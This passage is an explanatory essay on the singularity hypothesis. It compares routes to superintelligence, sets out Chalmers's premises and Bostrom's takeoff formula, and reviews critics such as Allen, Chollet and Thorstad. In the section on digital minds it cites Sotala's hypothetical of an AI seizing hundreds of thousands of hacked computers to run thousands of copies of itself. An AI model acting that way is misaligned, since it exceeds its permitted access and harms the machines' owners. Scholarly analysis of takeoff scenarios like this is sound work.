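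Kurzweil did not think it would be necessary to copy every detail of the brain. A full record of one brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genes that specify its initial design contain only about a hundred million bytes once repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. The neuroscientist David J. Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with understanding. Data about the brain might grow exponentially, as data about genes had, while insight into how it works grew much more slowly. The small size of the genome does not resolve this objection, because short instructions can still be very hard to interpret.

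In 2001 Kurzweil had described another way to produce the software, in which large neural networks would learn to read and then work through the world's books, journals and websites. He gave this method a few sentences and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". Today's chatbots use large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. This is much closer to the reading method than to copying the brain.

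### The merger and the date

Good expected machines to far exceed human intelligence, and Vinge wrote of the end of the human era. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. From about 2030, tiny robots in the brain would connect neurons to one another and to outside computers, and the artificial part of each person's thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He also expected that people could upload themselves, though he doubted that the copy would be the same person, since the original might still be alive. He regarded the resulting intelligence as human because it would come out of human civilisation. Calling it human is partly a choice of words, and people who declined the implants would still live among minds they could not understand. Kurzweil predicted that such minds would use a trivial share of their capacity to look after these people.

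His definition of the singularity reflects the merger. *The Next Big Thing?* (2005), a Los Angeles Times review of the book, reported that he was predicting "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He dated it to 2045, sixteen years after he expected human-level AI. He calculated that machines would have more computing capacity than all living human brains by the early 2030s, but he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

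Kurzweil acknowledged that growth in his model always stays finite, so that year has no special mathematical significance. If he had set the threshold at a million times human intelligence instead of a billion, the same curve would have given an earlier date. The 2029 forecast is easier to test because a machine either can or cannot do what it predicts, though people may disagree about the test.

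In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil kept both dates. The year 2025 has since passed without a molecular assembler or robots that can map a living brain from the inside. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, it will probably do so without the technology he expected to lead to it.

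## 2005 to 2026: why the other routes fell behind artificial intelligence

In 2005 Kurzweil still expected nanotechnology to arrive before human-level AI and help to produce it, and Vinge still counted biology and networks among the routes to a singularity. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the routes at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, two online guides to the book, list five: AI, whole brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom thought that having several routes made superintelligence more likely, but he did not treat AI as the surest. He expected gradual progress in existing technologies to lead eventually to emulation and biological enhancement, but thought the path to AI was less clear and might include sudden jumps.

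AI's main advantage comes after the first success. A feedback loop needs a product that can help design its successor. The loop runs faster if each cycle is short and people can copy, speed up and edit the product, and it goes further if the product has a high limit on its ability. The table applies these tests to Bostrom's five routes and to nanotechnology.

| Route | Does the product do design work? | Length of one turn | Copy, speed up, edit? | Ceiling |
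|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Yes, once the child has grown up | 20 to 30 years | None of these | What a biological brain can do |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Only through the user's own brain | Years of surgery and trials | The device, but not the user | The brain behind the device |
| Networks and organisations | Yes, through their members | Years | Slowly | Losses of efficiency with size |
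| Nanotechnology | No | No loop without a designer | The products can be copied | High for output, none for intelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes | Time to build faster computers or find useful edits | Easy to copy and speed up, hard to edit | Set by hardware at first |
| AI | Yes, if it is good enough at research | Months to years | All three, though editing is hard to predict | Unknown, probably far above the brain |

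### The advantages of running on a computer

Many of the entries for AI and emulation follow from both being software. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) grouped the benefits under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and listed human handicaps, such as biased reasoning, that a digital mind might avoid. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a similar list the same year in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*.

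Copying is the simplest advantage. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. A second copy of a digital worker needs only a computer to run on. As an illustration, Sotala imagined a digital mind taking over about 350,000 personal computers, as many as in the largest criminal networks of hacked machines. If each computer were a hundred times as fast as those of 2012, and the mind needed 10^13 operations a second, it could run 12,000 copies of itself. That number depends almost entirely on how much computation a mind needs. At 10^18 operations a second, the low end of Sotala's range for an emulated brain, all the computers together could not run one copy at full speed.

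Even a small difference in speed matters, since a mind that thinks 10 per cent faster than a person gains more than a month every year. Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through two billion cycles. A program wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because one cycle accomplishes very little and the brain has billions of neurons working at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded more narrowly that, because neurons are slow, the brain can't quickly carry out any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, whereas a computer can.

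Much of the recent growth in computing has come from using more processors side by side, which helps less than it might seem. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from n processors when a fraction f of the work can be divided among them:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90 per cent of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand of them finish it less than ten times as fast as one would, because the remaining tenth takes just as long. Sotala thought extra processors might still make a mind more capable by letting it follow more lines of thought at once.

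A digital mind could gain more from improving its own algorithms than from faster hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A digital mind might also pass a finished skill to other minds as a file.

But this requires a mind that its editors can understand, and Sotala assumed that engineers could build an AI to be easy to read and modify. The large neural networks behind today's chatbots are hard to read and modify because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that engineers only partly understand. Engineers can still retrain the networks and keep the versions that test well. Sotala had suggested a similar procedure for minds nobody fully understands, which was to make thousands of altered copies,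 test them for a long time and delete the failures. This method works, but it is slower and less certain than rewriting a program whose design is known.

### Embryo selection

For biology, the best-studied proposal is embryo selection. In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as intelligence. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly:

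gain = 15 × i(n) × √(h²/2)

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. The term i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, which is 1.54 for ten draws. The term h² is the share of the differences between people that the score can predict. The formula halves it because only about half of the genetic variation occurs among children of the same parents.

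*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to h² = 0.5. The second column shows the paper's estimates, and the other two apply the same formula to less favourable values.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom (h² = 0.5) | h² = 0.33 | h² = 0.14 |
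|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 12.9 |

The value 0.33 comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, which used it as a rough estimate of what common genetic variants could explain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, used 0.14 in a simulation of families with ten embryos each. In every column, going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because improvements on the best embryo so far become rarer and smaller.

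These figures assume a perfect score and no lost embryos. With the best score available in 2016, choosing from ten embryos would have gained about 3 IQ points, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. IVF patients usually have about five embryos, some of which don't survive freezing or fail to implant. Allowing for this in two groups of real patients reduced the gain to 0.39 and 0.68 points. For comparison, average scores on IQ tests rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Embryo scores have improved since 2016, and by 2025 companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling embryo rankings that included predicted intelligence. Even so, a gain of a few points for the small minority of children born through IVF would not produce intelligence far above the human level.

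Repeating the selection over several generations would achieve much more. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit at 65 points after five generations of choosing the best of ten, and at 130 points after ten generations. At 20 to 30 years a generation, five generations would take 100 to 150 years. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

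They also described a possible shortcut called iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them, select again and repeat. No one would have to be born in between, so several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University turned human skin cells into eggs and fertilised them, but most of the resulting embryos soon stopped developing, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the whole procedure more than ten years away, perhaps decades, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million for the first embryos.

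Even if the shortcut worked, it would speed up selection but not the feedback loop, because the children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method that produced them.

In principle, such a loop could be explosive. A participant in the discussion of *SRG 4* rewrote Good's 1965 argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. Neither version shows that each gain makes the next one easy enough. Another participant noted that someone cleverer than von Neumann would still lack the time to master every field, and would need other specialists to make the next generation. Copies of one machine could avoid this problem by each learning a different field and then sharing the results.

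### Interfaces, organisations and assemblers

A brain-computer interface records or stimulates brain activity so that a person can exchange information directly with a machine. Its uses so far are mostly medical. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device had 1,024 electrodes and let a paralysed man move a cursor at up to about 8 bits a second, although many of its thin threads had pulled out of the brain tissue. About a dozen people had the implant by September 2025. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported an implant that turned a patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. It got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary, but later systems have been much more accurate.

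These are valuable results for people who can't move or speak. For a healthy person, the devices would have to beat eyes, ears and fingers. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubted that the devices would lead to superintelligence, because surgery carries serious risks, the existing channels are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also thought that one person could not download another's knowledge, because every brain stores concepts differently.

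Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain. Suppose a scientist spends a fifth of the working day reading, typing and talking, and the rest thinking or waiting for experiments. A brain implant that cut the time spent reading, typing and talking to zero would make the scientist only 25 per cent faster. For a larger gain, the implant would have to do some of the thinking itself, so its designers would need AI to put in it.

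Organisations pass the first test because a company can redesign itself and become more capable through better communication or incentives. The philosopher James Bach argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala replied that an organisation can add members but can't make them think faster, and that large groups lose efficiency as members pursue their own interests. Workers who were copies of one mind might not have such conflicts, but Sotala was less sure about emulated people, who might co-operate no better than anyone else.

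Nanotechnology differs from the other routes because it does not produce a mind. Drexler's assemblers could copy themselves, but the copies would be no better than the original unless someone supplied a new design. If people did the designing, improvement would proceed at human speed. If machines did it, this would be the AI route with better factories. Self-copying devices could also evolve through random errors, as bacteria do, but this would be slow, and their makers would probably try to prevent it.

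No one has built such an assembler. The clearest recent progress in engineering molecules has come from AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. For now, AI is helping molecular engineers more than they are helping to create AI, the reverse of what Kurzweil expected.

### How many turns fit into 25 years

Suppose a human generation takes 25 years and an AI generation takes one. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 could begin research in about 2051. By then, 25 AI generations would have passed in the time of one human generation.

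The difference matters even when the improvement per generation is small. If every AI generation is 10 per cent better than the last at designing its successor, 25 generations multiply that ability by 1.1^25, or about 10.8. One human generation with the same gain multiplies it by 1.1. To keep up, the first generation of selected children would have to be almost eleven times as good at research as their parents. IQ points can't be converted directly into such multiples, but it is hard to see how a gain of 10 or 20 points could be enough.

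| Gain per turn | 1 human turn | 8 AI turns of about 3 years | 25 AI turns of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1.27 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 4.3 | 95 |

The comparison favors AI by counting every new model as a turn of the loop, though a model contributes only as much as it helps to build the next one. If human engineers do nearly all the work, 25 models are mostly the product of human research. Gains could also shrink from one generation to the next.

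In another respect it favors people, because AI turns could get shorter as machines take over more of the work, whereas cleverer parents would not have children who grew up faster. Ord found that generation time is decisive for how explosive a loop can become, which counts heavily against biology. People could improve the selection method while the first children are growing up, and could start a new group every year, but each group would take about 25 years to begin contributing.

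The routes also differ in how much intelligence they could produce. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation based on a public question-and-answer session, Bostrom wrote that the limits of information processing in machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10^40 operations a second, which is 10^15 times the highest figure in Sotala's range for running an emulated brain. Physical limits on computation are therefore unlikely to stop machines just above the human level, but nobody knows how much more intelligent a mind would become with 10^15 times as much computation.

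### Emulations are software too

The arguments about copying, speed and short turns apply almost as well to whole brain emulation. In Sotala's account, emulated researchers could drive the speed-up in computing that Solomonoff had described, until the time needed to build new machines held them up. An emulation would start with everything its original knew. Sotala also takes from Carl Shulman the point that, unlike employers of human staff, an emulation's owners could save a copy of a rested and motivated worker and use it to replace the running copy whenever that one grew tired, though this might mistreat the tired copy.

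The comparison with biology favours digital minds in general, so choosing AI over emulation requires a separate argument about which is likely to come first. In 2014, emulation looked like the more predictable project. Bostrom described how technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, photograph the slices with microscopes and use software to trace the connections between neurons. They would then add models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. He thought this would need very advanced technology but no deep new theory.

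Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulation estimated that running a brain in real time would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second, depending on how much detail the simulation needs. They expected a computer of that power to cost $1 million at some time between 2019 and 2044. The early end of that forecast proved too optimistic. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 operations a second on the standard benchmark in 2022. AI chips, which calculate less precisely, cost less for the same number of operations and might be good enough for emulation.

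Scanning is much further behind:

| What researchers have mapped | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of a roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Brain of a fruit-fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse brain | 2025 | About 200,000 cells and 523 million connections |

A human brain fills more than a million cubic millimetres and has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as an adult fly.

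A map of a brain's connections, or connectome, is also not enough to emulate it. Neuroscientists have had the roundworm's connectome for forty years and still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour in a computer. The map shows which neurons touch, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly each affects the next, how the connections change with learning, or what chemical signals pass through the surrounding fluid. In 2024, a simulation that combined the fly's connectome with very simple model neurons correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when the fly tastes sugar. This is encouraging for the method, but the simulation is far from a working copy of a particular fly and what it had learned.

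Emulation was also at a disadvantage because partial progress toward it might help AI first. Bostrom expected researchers to learn enough about the brain's methods to use them in "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from biology without copying it exactly, long before anyone could copy a whole person. AI developers can use whichever methods work, while an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain well enough for it to think.

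### Combined routes

Vinge hoped in 1993 that teams of people and computers would be a separate route to the singularity, and he used chess as an example. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Research is much less well defined than chess, so people may remain useful in it for longer, for instance in choosing what to study or running experiments.

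In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one participant argued that teams of people with steadily better AI have no upper limit and could keep the development of AI under control. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but maintained that people would still supply initiative and cover the AI's weak points. The second participant seems right about what drives the growth, since the people stay much the same while the AI improves, though who controls the team is a separate question.

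Biology and AI could also be combined in sequence. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI short of human level might speed up genetics enough to produce superintelligent people before AGI arrives, and that these people would make the transition to AGI safer. Bostrom found a similar order attractive because he wanted more competent people to oversee the arrival of machine intelligence, though he thought they would also bring it forward by making faster progress in computer science. The difficulty is again that children take years to grow up. AI that speeds up genetics can also speed up AI research, where developers can test a new idea in weeks or months.

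### Money and attention

The routes have not had equal support. In February 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, at $30 billion. A few months later investors valued Neuralink, which already had implants in patients, at about $9 billion. Emulation has no commercial project on a comparable scale. Some of AI's lead therefore reflects what investors chose to fund and what researchers chose to work on. Those choices can reinforce themselves, because results attract money that pays for further work. Expectations may also depend on academic training. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion wondered whether neuroscientists tend to expect emulation first and computer scientists tend to expect AI first.

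There are practical reasons for this support. A program that writes text or recognises images can earn money long before it is as capable as a person, while an emulation of a tenth of a brain may be useful only to neuroscientists. AI developers can also run thousands of experiments and delete the failures. Researchers can't do this with embryos or healthy brains, and many countries would prohibit the attempt.

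More funding would have helped some of these routes more than others. With AI's budgets since 2005, emulation researchers could have bought more microscopes and produced larger connectomes, and emulation might now be a serious competitor. Embryo selection would have gained better scores and perhaps laboratory-made eggs, but the oldest children born from a crash programme begun in 2005 would only now be old enough to start research.

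## 2010 to 2024: the argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

AI's short generation time helps it only if each generation is skilled enough at designing the next. Good assumed in 1965, without saying so, that each would be, and few academics examined the assumption over the next 45 years. Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put them off. His 2010 paper divided Good's reasoning into premises so that critics could say which one they rejected.

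### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
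4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument can succeed even if Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates are far too early. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

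Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid the question of whether a machine could be conscious. These are better reasons for thinking AI is possible than for expecting it in any particular century, and Chalmers accepted that the field's many failed predictions should make people more cautious.

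The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise would fail only if human intelligence were close to a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can create, and Chalmers saw little reason to expect that.

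The third premise is Good's explosion, for which Chalmers stated an assumption that Good had left out. This "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each gain is only half the one before, the thesis fails and intelligence levels off.

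Whether an increase is proportionate depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and Chalmers noted that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore also gave a version that doesn't mention intelligence. This version assumes a capacity G, such as programming ability, that grows at least in proportion when systems with more of it build their successors, and a capacity H that people care about, such as skill at science, that rises with G. If both exist, G explodes, and H with it. Good defined his machine as surpassing people at everything, but in this version an explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities far behind.

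Chalmers also listed what might prevent an intelligence explosion. The loop might not amplify intelligence, because intelligence has a ceiling, because people aren't clever enough to start the loop, or because returns diminish. It might amplify only abilities that matter little. Or something might stop it, such as a shortage of energy, a law, or an AI system whose goals lead it not to build a successor. He thought the most likely of these obstacles was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not ban such research, since a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

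In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had named as perhaps the most promising place to attack.

### Effort and recalcitrance

Premises about successive generations do not say how quickly one follows another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

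Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. The formula separates how much work the machines contribute from how hard the work has become. Suppose that machines do all the designing, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

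| As I rises, recalcitrance | Speed at which I rises | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Proportional to I² | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |
| Stays the same | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | A straight line |
| Rises in proportion to I² | Proportional to 1/I | Ever slower, as the square root of time |

Bostrom's example of an explosion uses the first row. Human effort is constant and the system doubles in ability every 18 months, until it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. If I = 1 at that moment, then:

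dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Here k is (ln 2)/18 per month, the 1 in brackets is human effort, and the I beside it is the machine's. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the results in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a critique of the whole argument. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes just under 18, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and thought one or the other was highly likely.

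The writer Ramez Naam expected recalcitrance to rise. In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But by the same rule, the team could not have built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If the team's intelligence is 1 and it did build such an AI, the rule gives successive minds intelligences of about 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. This limit applies only if each mind has to design its successor from scratch in a fixed time. If each builds on its predecessors' work, the squared difficulty produces the straight line in the third row, so Naam's assumption prevents an explosion but does not stop progress.

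In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how to find out which kind of growth to expect. His subject was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to build faster computers, better algorithms or better designs for minds. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve and say which curves history has already ruled out. The relevant history included Moore's law, chess programs and human evolution. For example, a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but people have achieved far more than three times as much, which seems to count against steeply diminishing returns. But people also have thousands of years of accumulated culture, and if culture deserves most of the credit, the comparison is weak evidence about brains. Yudkowsky presented the report largely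 as a set of open questions, which Good had not asked because he took the returns for granted.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The article disputed Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045, and challenged the claim Chalmers had used as his first premise.

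Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. They thought the brake also applied to AI research, which did not seem to be improving exponentially.

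Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who worked at Allen's own brain institute, calculated how long it would take to work out the interactions among two million neurons in the visual cortex. His estimate, reported in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, was about ten million years, even if the tools improved in the manner of Moore's law. But he also suggested that if brains group their components into modules, as electronic circuits do, scientists would not need to study every possible combination of parts.

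In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without having read it. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon gave a better reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This was too optimistic about brains, since the roundworm's connectome has not been enough to reproduce the worm. But people have since built large language models without a detailed science of the brain, and they only partly understand the models themselves. The complexity brake has therefore become a poor argument against AI, though it is still a good one against early brain emulation.

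Even if the brake worked as Allen and Greaves supposed, it would only delay a singularity. In an extract in the online reading list *Existential risk from AI*, they accept that one might occur some day, though only after "a very long time". Allen died in 2018, before the release of the chatbots that tested his argument.

### Intelligence and its environment

In November 2017, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", which argued against the idea that a machine could become more intelligent by improving itself in isolation. He later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility". In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet held that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argued that most human intelligence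 lies in civilisation and that the environment, not the brain, currently limits it, so a genius born in the Stone Age would not have invented the computer.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since its discoveries produce better instruments for further discoveries. Yet he thought it had advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grew enormously. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but only linearly.

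This is an objection to the proportionality thesis and the assumption that intelligence can be measured on one scale. Chalmers's version with G and H partly avoids it, because programming ability can improve even if no one has settled what general intelligence is. But the environment still matters, because a better programmer may have to wait just as long for the results of an experiment.

Yudkowsky answered within days, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't become scientists, so the environment cannot explain everything. He also cited the recent rapid improvement of programs that play the board game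 Go. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer. AI research falls between Go and biology, because its experiments run on computers but can take weeks.

If progress comes from a civilisation of many minds sharing and accumulating knowledge, as Chollet argues, a large population of AI systems could make progress in the same way. His essay is therefore a stronger objection to one machine rewriting itself alone, which is close to how Good described the explosion, than to an industry that gradually replaces its researchers with software.

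In 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build AGI and use it to speed up science. This is more ambitious than his essay might suggest, but it does not retract the essay's rejection of explosive progress, since science could speed up considerably without its progress becoming explosive.

### Growth that levels off

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raised a more general objection in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, whose third edition appeared in 2010. They noted that earlier technologies had followed S-shaped curves, in which exponential growth eventually tapers off, and saw no good reason to extrapolate the present curve to near-infinite growth. They added that designing far more intelligent machines might belong to a class of problems so hard that even exponentially better computers would not help much.

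The usual equation for an S-curve is dI/dt = gI(1 − I/M), where g is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while I is far below M, and levels off as I approaches it. When I is 10, a ceiling of 100 reduces the percentage growth rate by a tenth, and a ceiling of 1,000 reduces it by a hundredth. With noisy data, a forecaster could easily fail to tell the two ceilings apart.

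Human population shows how badly such extrapolation can go wrong. Thorstad notes that the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or faster. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the earlier data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population this year is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

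The S-curve is an objection to the third premise, but Chalmers's argument needs only enough growth to reach AI++, not infinite growth. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring humans close to the upper limit of intelligence. An S-curve that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would still include an intelligence explosion. Russell and Norvig would have needed evidence of a much lower limit to rule one out, and they didn't claim to know where the limits are.

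Russell has since become much more concerned about superintelligence, and Thorstad counts Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) among the defences of the singularity hypothesis. Norvig co-wrote an essay in 2023 arguing that AGI had already arrived. That claim concerns Chalmers's first premise and is compatible with an S-curve.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that anyone has given good reasons to accept the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. He argues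 that supporters of such an extraordinary claim must provide extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes this difficulty to the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too. Bottlenecks also limit the whole process to the speed of its slowest part, much as in Amdahl's law. Physical limits constrain progress as well, since transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

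The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

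Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is persuasive. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing's ability to design machines may have been far above average, and that early computers could not design anything. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the hundredth improvement would lead to another of the same size.

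Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He considers some plausible but modest, such as giving an AI system more books to learn from. He thinks others mostly restate the hope that progress will be easy, such as the possibility that one clever software idea could produce superintelligence. Bostrom had also appealed to Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it was roughly constant. Thorstad answers that sustaining it took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

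That conclusion confuses the effort needed for each *doubling*, which rose eighteenfold, with the effort needed for each additional *unit*, which is how Bostrom defined recalcitrance. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still produce hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence does not rise that way.

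The evidence for that claim depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed this difficulty about scales. Neither scale measures the ability to design better AI, which is the ability the proportionality thesis concerns.

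Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong one and almost as worrying for AI safety. They also present evidence that strong growth is plausible in machine learning. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, says the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but rapid changes that matter for safety are credible. This is a partial concession to Thorstad, who was attacking the strong version.

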